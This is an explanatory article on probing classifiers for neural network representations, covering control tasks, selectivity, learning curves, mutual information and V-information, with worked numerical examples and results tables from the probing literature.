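# Measuring what probes extract from neural representations when the amount of training data counts

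## What a probe is and why its accuracy is hard to read

A neural network that processes text turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and recomputes that vector at every layer. Nobody can tell by looking at the numbers whether they record, for example, that a word is a noun. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the vectors of a finished network to test whether they can predict a chosen property of the input. The network stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while the probe learns. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) traces it to 2015 work on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Within a few years, researchers were also probing translation systems, sentence encoders and image networks.

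A probe's score reflects both what the network's vectors contain and what the probe learned from its labelled examples. This complicates the usual inference that if a probe predicts a property well, the vectors must contain it.

### One probe from start to finish

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a typical probe to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The labels come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word has one of 45 tags. In "Soon she was running the office", "soon" is tagged as an adverb and "office" as a singular noun.

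The experimenter runs the sentences through ELMo, stores the 1,024-number vector that one chosen layer computes for each word, and labels each vector with its word's tag. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, reused the set-up and counted 950,028 vector-tag pairs from 39,832 training sentences. The simplest probe, a linear one, multiplies the vector by a matrix with one row per tag, adds a constant for each tag, and rescales the 45 results into probabilities. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe puts one or two hidden layers, here of 1,000 units each, between the vector and the tags. Training adjusts the probe's weights to give the true tags more probability, and stops once the loss on a separate set of 1,700 sentences no longer improves.

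Finally the probe tags sentences that it did not train on, and its accuracy is the share of words whose most probable tag is the right one. On ELMo's first layer the linear probe reached 97.2% and the probe with one hidden layer 97.3%. (Hewitt and Liang scored on the same 1,700 sentences that decide when training stops. Voita and Titov preferred the 2,416 test sentences for that reason.)

Belinkov points out that a probe's accuracy, such as 97.2%, depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe and the probe's dataset, and that it means little without something to compare it with.

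### From accuracy to information

Accuracy measures only whether the probe's top guess is right. The alternatives mostly use the probe's probabilities directly, and they rest on five quantities from information theory. In what follows, $R$ is the representation (the vector a network computes for an input at a given layer), $Y$ is the label and $N$ is the number of labelled examples the probe trains on. In our example, the only two labels are noun and verb, and three quarters of the words are nouns.

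The surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A verb with probability 0.25 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and a noun with probability 0.75 has a surprisal of 0.415 bits.

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the average surprisal, $0.75 \times 0.415 + 0.25 \times 2 = 0.811$ bits. It measures the uncertainty of someone who knows only the proportions.

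Cross-entropy, also called log loss, is the average surprisal of the true labels under a predictor's probabilities, which may be wrong. A predictor that assigns probability 0.5 each to nouns and verbs has a cross-entropy of 1 bit. This exceeds the entropy by 0.189 bits, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the predictor's. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

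Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about $Y$ from knowing $R$, for an observer who knows the true joint distribution:

$$I(R;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R).$$

Suppose $R$ is $a$ for half of the words and $b$ for the other half. Every $a$-word is a noun, and the $b$-words split evenly between nouns and verbs. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is 0 bits for the $a$-words and 1 bit for the $b$-words, so $H(Y \mid R)$ is 0.5 bits and the mutual information is $0.811 - 0.5 = 0.311$ bits. Mutual information is written with a semicolon because it is symmetric ($R$ is as informative about $Y$ as $Y$ is about $R$). Measures that depend on direction are written with an arrow instead, as in $I(R \to Y)$.

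A probe is trained on $N$ examples, without access to the joint distribution. Suppose it learns to assign "noun" a probability of 0.9 on $a$ and 0.5 on $b$. Its cross-entropy is then 0.576 bits, and subtracting this from $H(Y)$ gives an estimate of 0.235 bits. The true mutual information is 0.311 bits, and the difference is the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's. As Voita and Titov note, this estimate cannot exceed the mutual information when the averages are taken over the true distribution.

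Accuracy does not reflect the 0.311 bits that $R$ carries about the label. The best possible guesser in the example is right on every $a$-word and half of the $b$-words, which makes 75%, but calling every word a noun also gives 75%. In practice, a probe can also have good accuracy while its estimated information is negative. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) describes probes that predict the answer letter, one of four, from the hidden states of vision-language models. One of them was right 66% of the time, but its held-out cross-entropy was 1.307 nats, higher than the label entropy of 1.267 nats. The subtraction above therefore gives −0.040 nats of extracted information. The probe's top guesses were often right, but it gave them too little probability.

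### Probes on untrained networks

Zhang and Bowman (2018) produced the first result that cast doubt on probe accuracy while studying which training task teaches a network the most grammar, in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. Their networks were LSTMs, which read a sentence word by word and carry a state forward, and their baseline was untrained LSTMs with random weights. They trained MLP probes on all the labelled sentences, then on 10% and 1% of them. The table gives part-of-speech accuracy in percent on the first layer. The language model was trained on 63 million sentences, and the last column is a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag without using a network.

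| Labelled sentences | Untrained network | Language model | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.7–93.8 | 96.7 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.5–90.6 | 96.0 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

With all the labeled examples, the network trained on 63 million sentences scores about three points higher than the untrained one. With 1% of the examples, it scores twenty points higher, and the untrained network drops below the lookup table. The same thing happened on a finer task with 1,327 possible labels for how words combine into phrases, where the gap between the two networks grew from about 8 points to more than 20.

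Zhang and Bowman explain this by memorisation. A word and its neighbours can still be recovered from the vector a randomly weighted network produces, so a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. They tested part of this explanation by training classifiers to identify a nearby word from a single vector, with about 1,000 candidate words. The classifiers did better on vectors from the untrained networks than on vectors from any trained one. This shows that the untrained vectors held the information needed for memorising, but not directly that the tagging probes used it. It is also evence in favour of the trained networks, because their vectors gave better results on tags despite giving worse results on word identity.

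The problem persists in newer networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports sentiment probes on BERT, another pretrained language model, using 1,000 sentences. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from randomly reinitialised copies of the network. However, the problem depends on the property being probed. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes for whether a statement is true had an AUROC of 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.50 and 0.58 on the same model with randomised weights. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A plausible reason for the difference is that single words often convey sentiment, and information about single words remains after the weights are randomised, whereas the truth of a statement depends on how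 its words fit together.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang kept the trained network and randomised the labels. For each word type, that is, each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 tags at random, in proportion to how common the tags are, and gave it to every occurrence of the word. If "office" happens to draw the past-tense tag, it is a past-tense verb in every sentence. They call this a control task. Nothing about English predicts these labels, so the probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag, and on words absent from its training data it can only guess. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, in percent:

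| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe gains a tenth of a point on real tags and more than twenty points on nonsense tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the usual way to keep probes simple, did not help here. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, as did cutting the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 or 400. Zhang and Bowman had also reduced the training data, which helps because a probe needs fewer examples to learn part-of-speech regularities than to learn an arbitrary list of words.

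Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. The second layer's accuracy was barely above the untrained network's, but its selectivity was 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer has slightly higher accuracy because word identities are easier to read from it. Accuracy differences this small can also depend on the random seed. When Voita and Titov reran a two-hidden-layer probe with different seeds, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31% with one seed, but with another layer 1 scored 97.38% and layer 2 scored 97.48%.

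Low selectivity is limited evidence against a probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble language: "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's tag. Control labels also depend on word identity, which representations encode, so a probe's success on them is partly due to the representation. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on control tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It was the worst of the methods compared when judged by selectivity, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite.

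Selectivity can even be negative for a property that the network is visibly learning. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks selectivity through the training of two language models. For the length and depth of grammatical dependencies, selectivity rose steadily during training but was below zero at every checkpoint, because memorising a label for each word was easier than decoding the true value.

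The control also has to match the shortcut that the probe could take. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tests probes for the number of characters in a word on words that never occur in the training data. Memorising the training words therefore doesn't help the probes, and a word-type control isn't needed. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will lead a model to the right answer when patched into it. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in question outperform this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

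In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still ask for control-task baselines as standard practice, and they take high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That seems a little strong, because a control task rules out only the shortcut its designer had in mind.

### The learning curve

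Both findings turned on the size of the probe's training set, so it makes sense to look at the score for every size at once. The learning curve plots a probe's cross-entropy on held-out data against the number of labels it trained on. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, call it the loss-data curve and define its height at $N$ as

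$$L(N) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \hat p_N(Y \mid R)\right],$$

where $\hat p_N$ is the probe after training on $N$ examples and the average runs over new examples as well as over possible training sets of that size.

Suppose we train probes on two representations, A and B, to predict one of two equally common labels. A probe that has learned nothing has a loss of 1 bit. With A, the loss falls to 0.15 bits after 200 labels and 0.10 after 1,000, then stays flat. With B, it is still 0.95 bits after 1,000 labels and 0.6 after 20,000, and it reaches 0.10 only after half a million. Even if both measured the loss correctly, someone with a million labels would call the two representations equal, while someone with 1,000 would conclude that B contains almost no information about the label.

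Curves can also cross, in which case the ranking depends on $N$. In Zhang and Bowman's results, for example, the lookup table is more accurate than the untrained network with 1% of the labels but less accurate with 10%.

### Presence, ease and use

"The network knows parts of speech" can mean three different things, and Belinkov complains that people often refer to them with words like "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining those words.

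A representation that preserves its whole input contains information about every property of that input. Hewitt and Liang remark that an expressive enough probe with enough data could then learn any task from it. Probes on untrained networks do well when trained on many labels largely for this reason. But a low score does not prove that the information is absent, since the probe may be too weak or have seen too few examples.

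How easily a probe can extract the information differs between the trained and untrained LSTM, and between A and B. It also depends on the kind of probe and the training size $N$, so accuracy at a single training size shows only part of the picture. Description length, for example, counts the effort of learning as well as the probe's mistakes.

A probe's score cannot show whether the network uses the property the probe detects, however little data the probe needed. Barez and colleagues point out that a vector may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads. Testing whether the network uses the property requires an intervention, such as removing it from the vectors and checking whether the network's output changes.

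## Why mutual information cannot rank representations

Unlike a probe's accuracy, the mutual information between a representation and a label doesn't depend on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, by Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, proposed it as the proper target of probing. The paper also proved that, under mild assumptions, every invertible representation of a sentence has the same mutual information with a label as the sentence itself, so mutual information can't rank these representations.

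### Probing as an estimate

Nobody can calculate $I(R;Y)$ directly for a real network, because that requires the true label probabilities $p(Y \mid R)$. A probe estimates them with its own probabilities $q(Y \mid R)$. As in the noun-and-verb example, subtracting the probe's cross-entropy $H_q(Y \mid R)$ from $H(Y)$ gives a lower bound on $I(R;Y)$. The gap between the bound and $I(R;Y)$ is the average KL divergence between $p$ and $q$.

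A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues advise researchers to use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. The usual advice was to keep probes simple so that they could not learn the task by themselves. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has just learned the task, which Pimentel and colleagues call a false dichotomy. If the target is $I(R;Y)$, a probe that has learned the task perfectly has $q = p$, so its bound equals the target. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning a language includes memorising its words.

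### Why invertible representations tie

The next step uses the data processing inequality, which states that processing cannot add information. For any function $f$,

$$I(f(R);Y) \le I(R;Y).$$

Because $f(R)$ is computed from $R$, $I(R;Y)$ equals $I(f(R);Y)$ plus the information $R$ adds about $Y$ when $f(R)$ is already known. This second term is never negative, so applying $f$ cannot increase the information about $Y$. In the noun-and-verb example, mapping both $a$ and $b$ to the same symbol loses all 0.311 bits, while swapping $a$ and $b$ loses none because the swap can be reversed.

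Now let $S$ be a sentence and $R$ the vectors that BERT computes for it. Since $R$ is a function of $S$, the inequality gives $I(R;Y) \le I(S;Y)$. If different sentences always get different vectors, there is also a function $g$ that turns $R$ back into $S$. Applying the inequality to $g$ gives $I(S;Y) = I(g(R);Y) \le I(R;Y)$. Both can hold only if

$$I(R;Y) = I(S;Y).$$

BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the plain text does, because the mapping from text to vectors has an inverse. The same is true of ELMo, and of any network with random weights whose mapping has an inverse.

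The argument assumes that the network is deterministic, that no two words in context get the same vector, and that the vectors are exact real numbers, with no rounding. Pimentel and colleagues defend the uniqueness assumption by arguing that a coincidence is infinitely unlikely, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. Counting alone doesn't quite prove uniqueness, since a network could output zeros for every sentence, but there is now a proof for one large class of models.

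In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right design of GPT-2 and Llama. They showed that the hidden state is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights, and that for any two different prompts, some setting of the weights gives them different hidden states. A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, so the weights that give both prompts the same hidden state form such a set. Random initialisation avoids this set with probability one, and gradient descent with standard step sizes never moves the weights into it. They also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no two the same, even though real models round their numbers.

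The proof covers both trained and untrained transformers, so mutual information cannot measure the effect of training on them. The theorem does not cover LSTMs, but if Zhang and Bowman's trained and untrained LSTMs were both invertible, mutual information would not distinguish them either.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the cause is not missing information. That holds for properties that depend only on the text so far. In a left-to-right model, the vector for "love" at the start of "love is blind" is the same whatever comes next, so it doesn't determine whether this "love" is a noun. BERT uses context from both directions and does not have this limit, but the theorem doesn't cover BERT.

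An inverse can exist but require a lot of computation. Nikolaou and colleagues recover a prompt from its hidden states one token at a time, running the model on candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. Using the model's own weights and the states at every position, they recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds on average. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the problem as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently. Mutual information does not account for that difficulty, so it would also count an encrypted message as fully informative. V-information accounts for it by limiting which predictors the observer may use.

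### Random vectors for words

A small example shows how little mutual information depends on how a representation arranges its contents. Suppose a language has four equally common words: "office" and "river", which are always nouns, "eat", which is always a verb, and "love", which is a noun half of the time. Five eighths of the occurrences are nouns, so the entropy of the tag, $H(Y)$, is 0.954 bits. Once the word $W$ is known, the tag is uncertain only for "love". That uncertainty is 1 bit and applies to a quarter of the occurrences, so $H(Y \mid W)$ is 0.25 bits. The mutual information between the word and the tag is therefore $0.954 - 0.25 = 0.704$ bits.

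Suppose one embedding places the nouns close together, while another assigns each word 300 fixed random numbers. In both, each word has a single vector that no other word shares, so the mutual information is exactly 0.704 bits for both. Numbering the words from 1 to 4 would give the same value.

A probe would perform very differently on the two embeddings. If its training data contain "office", "eat" and "love" but not "river", it can use the first embedding to guess that "river" is a noun, because the vector for "river" lies near the one for "office". With random vectors, it has no basis for guessing the tag. The observer in the definition of mutual information doesn't have this problem because it already knows the true tag probabilities for every vector.

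### Control functions and gain

Even with perfect probes, a researcher may want to know how much of a score comes from word identity alone. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) still raises this concern about probes for grammatical categories. Hewitt and Liang addressed it by randomising the labels, while Pimentel and colleagues degraded the representation instead.

A control function $c$ maps the representation to something simpler. Theirs first recovers the word from its BERT vector, which the uniqueness assumption makes possible in principle, and then looks up a vector for that word that ignores the context. In practice the experimenter simply starts from the word. The gain is the information that the control function removes:

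$$G = I(R;Y) - I(c(R);Y) = I(R;Y \mid c(R)) \ge 0.$$

If $R$ is invertible and the control keeps only the word, the gain equals $I(S;Y \mid W)$, the information that the sentence adds about the tag once the word is known. This quantity is a property of the language, such as English or Korean, and does not depend on BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept that we can therefore learn about the language from a perfect probe, but not about the representation.

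Real probes are imperfect, so the estimated gain is the control probe's cross-entropy minus the BERT probe's. The experiments used multilingual BERT on eleven languages. The labels were parts of speech (13 to 16 tags) and dependency labels (24 to 48), which name the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. Each estimate involved training 50 MLP probes with different settings, keeping the one with the lowest validation loss and measuring its cross-entropy on test data. The main control was fastText, a pretrained embedding with one vector per word. All values in the table are in bits. The middle three columns are cross-entropies on parts of speech, and both gains are over fastText.

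| Language | Training words (tags) | BERT | fastText | Fixed random vectors | Gain, tags | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.83 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.87 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.68 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
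| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.43 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.41 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.86 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.81 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

BERT's vectors removed at least 76% of the entropy of the tags and 65% of that of the dependency labels in every language, with averages of 88% and 80%. Most of this reduction was available from the word alone. On tags, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, by at most 8.8% of the tag entropy. On dependency labels, it beat fastText in all eleven, and the largest margin was 12% of the label entropy, in English.

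The 12% understates the gain because it is a share of the total label entropy. FastText left 1.00 bit of uncertainty about English dependency labels and BERT left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of what fastText left. For tags, little uncertainty remained because few words are ambiguous. The true gain cannot exceed $H(Y \mid W)$, which is estimated at between 0.06 bits (Czech and Finnish) and 0.48 bits (Marathi) by counting each word's tags in the treebanks. These estimates tend to be too low when data are scarce.

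The negative numbers are more telling, since the true gain is never negative. The estimated gain is off by the difference between two KL divergences:

$$\hat G = G + \mathrm{KL}_{c} - \mathrm{KL}_{R},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_R$ is the error of the probe on BERT and $\mathrm{KL}_c$ is the error of the probe on the control. In Turkish, the probe on BERT must have been further from the true probabilities than the probe on fastText, by at least 0.13 bits if we ignore sampling error in the test data.

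Comparing fastText with fixed random vectors shows the same problem without BERT. If every word has its own vector, the two carry identical information about the tag, as in the four-word example. Yet the probes' cross-entropies differ by 0.33 bits in English and 0.94 bits in Tamil, so the gap is due to estimation. In Tamil, BERT's estimated gain is −0.11 bits over fastText and 0.82 bits over the random vectors, although the true gain is the same in both cases.

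An estimated gain can also be positive when the true gain is zero. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) constructs a case in which the added representation is a function of the baseline, so it adds no information. The best logistic regression still improves by about 0.026 nats, because it can't use the same information in the baseline's original form.

Pimentel and colleagues end by recommending that researchers study ease of extraction instead, which they leave undefined. (Pimentel and Cotterell later revised the framework itself, with Bayesian mutual information.)

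### Are control tasks and control functions the same check?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's question by rearranging the cross-entropy:

$$H_q(Y \mid R) = H(Y) - I(R;Y) + \mathrm{KL}_R.$$

A probe can have a low loss because $I(R;Y)$ is high or because $\mathrm{KL}_R$ is low, and a low $\mathrm{KL}_R$ means that the probe has learned the task well, so the dichotomy is valid after all. By the invertibility argument, $H(Y)$ and $I(R;Y)$ are the same for all invertible representations of a sentence. The equation then implies that any difference between the expected losses of these representations comes from $\mathrm{KL}_R$, which counts as estimation error in the mutual information view. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) likewise distinguishes information content from ease of extraction.

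Zhu and Rudzicz then apply the same equation to a control task, measuring it by cross-entropy where Hewitt and Liang used accuracy. The loss on the random labels minus the loss on the real ones is

$$I(R;Y) + \mathrm{KL}_{c} - \mathrm{KL}_{R} + \text{constant},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_c$ is now the probe's error on the random labels. This is the same error as in the estimated gain, up to the constant. Both controls work if the probe fits the control problem about as well as it fits the real one, and nobody can check that, because neither KL divergence is computable.

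Part of their derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's labels violate this assumption because they depend on the word. This doesn't matter when choosing between probes on one representation, because the affected term is the same for every probe and becomes part of the constant.

The experiment gives weaker support than Zhu and Rudzicz claim. They trained probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 settings in English, French and Spanish, and ranked the settings by selectivity and by estimated gain. The rank correlations between the two orderings were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14. They describe this as high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one type of control gives correlations just as low (0.06 to 0.18). With correlations this low, the two criteria would usually pick different probes. They also measured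 selectivity in accuracy and gain in cross-entropy, whereas the derivation uses cross-entropy for both. None of the three correlations they tested compares selectivity and gain with both in cross-entropy.

### Certifying mutual information from samples

A separate difficulty would remain even if mutual information could tell representations apart. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that turns $N$ samples into a lower bound and that is right 99% of the time whatever the true distribution. They prove that for $N \ge 50$ such a method will, with probability at least 0.96, report no more than

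$$2 \ln N + 5 \text{ nats}.$$

The proof replaces the true distribution with a substitute that keeps the most common outcomes, roughly the top $N^2$ of them times a constant, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the same number of rare outcomes. A sample of size $N$ will almost never contain the same rare outcome twice, so samples from the two distributions look alike. The substitute has only about $N^2$ outcomes, up to a constant factor, so its entropy is at most about $2 \ln N$ plus a constant. A lower bound on entropy that must also hold for the substitute cannot exceed this value. Mutual information between discrete variables never exceeds the entropy of either one, so a certified lower bound on it has the same limit.

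Certifying 100 bits of mutual information would take about 90 trillion samples, which rules out certifying how much of a whole article a vector preserves. The limit hardly matters for part-of-speech probing, since 45 tags have an entropy of at most 3.8 nats and the limit is already 12.8 nats at 50 samples. With few label types, the label entropy is easy to estimate, and subtracting the held-out cross-entropy from it gives a usable lower bound on the mutual information. But a higher lower bound for representation A than for B doesn't show that A carries more information, because B's probe may just have been worse.

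McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guaranteed lower bound and estimating mutual information as the difference between two cross-entropies. In a synthetic test with a true value of 106.3 nats, this method gave 104.2, while the best lower-bound estimator gave 62.0. They tuned every method against the true value, so these are best-case results. On pairs of related news articles the estimate was 120 bits, and on shuffled pairs it was −2.4 bits. Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on an entropy, but the difference between them is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information. The estimated gain has the same defect.

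### Where mutual information is the right measure

Mutual information limits how well any predictor can do, however powerful it is. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses it this way. A model computes its answer from the prompt alone, so its answer cannot carry more information about the correct answer than the prompt does, and scaling cannot remove this limit. Mutual information is also a sensible measure for privacy, where the concern is what a determined adversary could recover. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a company storing hidden states is in effect storing its users' text.

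Mutual information can also separate representations when some have lost information. *Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement* (2026) uses the cross-entropy bound to estimate how much information the features of noisy speech contain about phonemes, at different noise levels and layers. Noise destroys information, so a drop in the estimate as noise increases can be a real loss. A rise from one layer to the next is harder to interpret, because the network computes each layer from the one before. A layer taken as a whole therefore can't contain more information than the previous one, although a single vector can gain information from other positions.

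Other researchers discard information on purpose so that they can measure the rest. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) study how far ahead a model's hidden states anticipate its output. They compress each block of hidden states into one of at most 1,024 discrete codes, count how often pairs of codes occur together and calculate the mutual information from the counts. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) also discretises embeddings, to estimate how much information they retain about the input. The original states cannot be recovered from the codes, so representations no longer all get the same value, but the values depend on the compression. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore compare values only within a fixed set-up.

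They chose mutual information over probes partly because a probe's loss depends on how variable its target is. Their example is a target that is always zero, which a probe predicts perfectly from a vector that contains no information about it. This is a good objection to comparing raw losses across targets, but subtracting the loss from $H(Y)$ already deals with it. The entropy of a constant is zero and so is the probe's loss, so the difference is zero.

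Some work still treats probe scores as estimates of mutual information. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) trains logistic regression probes on each layer of six models for tabular data and describes their performance as approximating the mutual information between the embedding and the label. Probes trained on one layer worked better on later layers than on earlier ones, and the paper concludes that each layer adds new features and keeps the old ones. This could be right, because the vector for one row of a table can gain information from other rows through attention. But a logistic regression would also improve if the later layers only rearranged existing information so that a flat boundary separates the classes, and the probe scores can't distinguish the two explanations.

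## V-information: what a limited family of probes can extract

Mutual information does not depend on how a vector arranges its contents, because it assumes an observer who can use any function of the vector. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) restrict the observer to a chosen set of predictors and measure how much the representation improves the best prediction that set allows. They call this predictive V-information, and other papers call it usable information.

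### The definition

A predictive family $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of predictors an observer may use, such as all linear logistic probes on a 1,024-dimensional vector. Each member $f$ turns a vector $r$ into label probabilities $f[r]$. It also has an output $f[\varnothing]$ for an observer who sees no vector.

The family must meet one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If some member outputs a distribution $P$ over labels for some input, the family must also contain a member that outputs $P$ for every input and when given no input. The observer can then always ignore the vector. A logistic probe ignores it when the weights are zero and only the constant for each label remains.

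V-entropy is the lowest expected loss that the family can reach, without the vector or with it:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](Y)\right].$$

The symbol inf stands for the infimum, the lowest value that the members reach or come arbitrarily close to. V-information is the difference:

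$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R).$$

V-information resembles the usual subtraction of a probe's cross-entropy from the label entropy, but it averages over the true distribution and uses the best predictor in the family, whether or not anyone could find that predictor from data.

### Why it is never negative

Let the distribution $P$ be the best prediction without the vector. By optional ignorance, the family contains a predictor that receives the vector but always outputs $P$, and its loss is $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$. The best predictor with access to the vector does at least as well, so $I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y) \ge 0$. If $R$ and $Y$ are independent, the V-information is zero, because predictions that depend on $r$ cannot have a lower loss than the best constant prediction.

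The condition matters even for simple probes. Suppose three quarters of the words are nouns, as in the earlier example, and $R$ is +1 or −1 at random, unrelated to the label. With any nonzero weight, a logistic probe without a constant term gives "noun" a probability above one half for one value of $R$ and equally far below for the other. Its loss is lowest when the weight is zero, where it outputs 0.5 and the loss is 1 bit. If the same probe may output 0.75 when given no input, its loss without $R$ is 0.811 bits, and the V-information is 0.811 − 1 = −0.189 bits. Adding a constant term to the probe raises this to zero.

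Enlarging the family cannot raise either V-entropy, but their difference, the V-information, can rise or fall. With ordinary classification probes it cannot fall, because every family can output the true label proportions, which makes $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ equal to $H(Y)$. In this case the V-information also cannot exceed the mutual information, since no predictor beats the true conditional probabilities.

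### How processing can raise it

Processing an input can increase its V-information about a label, whereas the data processing inequality rules this out for mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with text encrypted by RSA, which can't be decrypted efficiently without the private key. An observer with unlimited computation could still recover the original, so the encrypted and original texts have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic of the message. But if $\mathcal V$ is a class of ordinary language-processing models, the V-information of the encrypted text is close to zero, and decrypting the text raises it to whatever the models can learn from the original.

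Xu and colleagues say that computation creates usable information. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) say more carefully in *Data Checklist* that processing makes existing information more usable without adding any. For classification probes, usable information still cannot exceed the mutual information.

Two bits are enough to show the effect. Let $Y$ and $K$ be independent fair bits, and compare the representations $A = (Y, K)$ and $B = (Y \text{ xor } K, K)$. The xor of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so $K$ is a key that scrambles $Y$ in $B$.

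| $Y$ | $K$ | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Each representation determines $Y$, so each has 1 bit of mutual information with $Y$. Let $\mathcal V$ be the family of linear logistic probes, which compute a score $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + c$ and turn it into a probability that $Y = 1$.

The family extracts the full bit from $A$. With $w_1 = 10$, $w_2 = 0$ and $c = -5$, the probe gives the true label a probability of 0.993 and has a loss of 0.01 bits. Larger weights bring the loss as close to zero as we like.

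From $B$ it extracts nothing. The scores at (0, 0) and (1, 1), where $Y = 0$, add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$, and so do the scores at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where $Y = 1$. The average score is therefore the same for both labels, whatever the weights. The logistic loss is convex, so spreading the scores around their average can only add to it, and the lowest possible loss is the 1 bit that comes from answering 0.5 every time. The V-information is 0 bits. (A linear threshold still classifies three of the four cases correctly, so a probe on $B$ can have 75% accuracy. It pays for the fourth case with enough loss to cancel the gain.)

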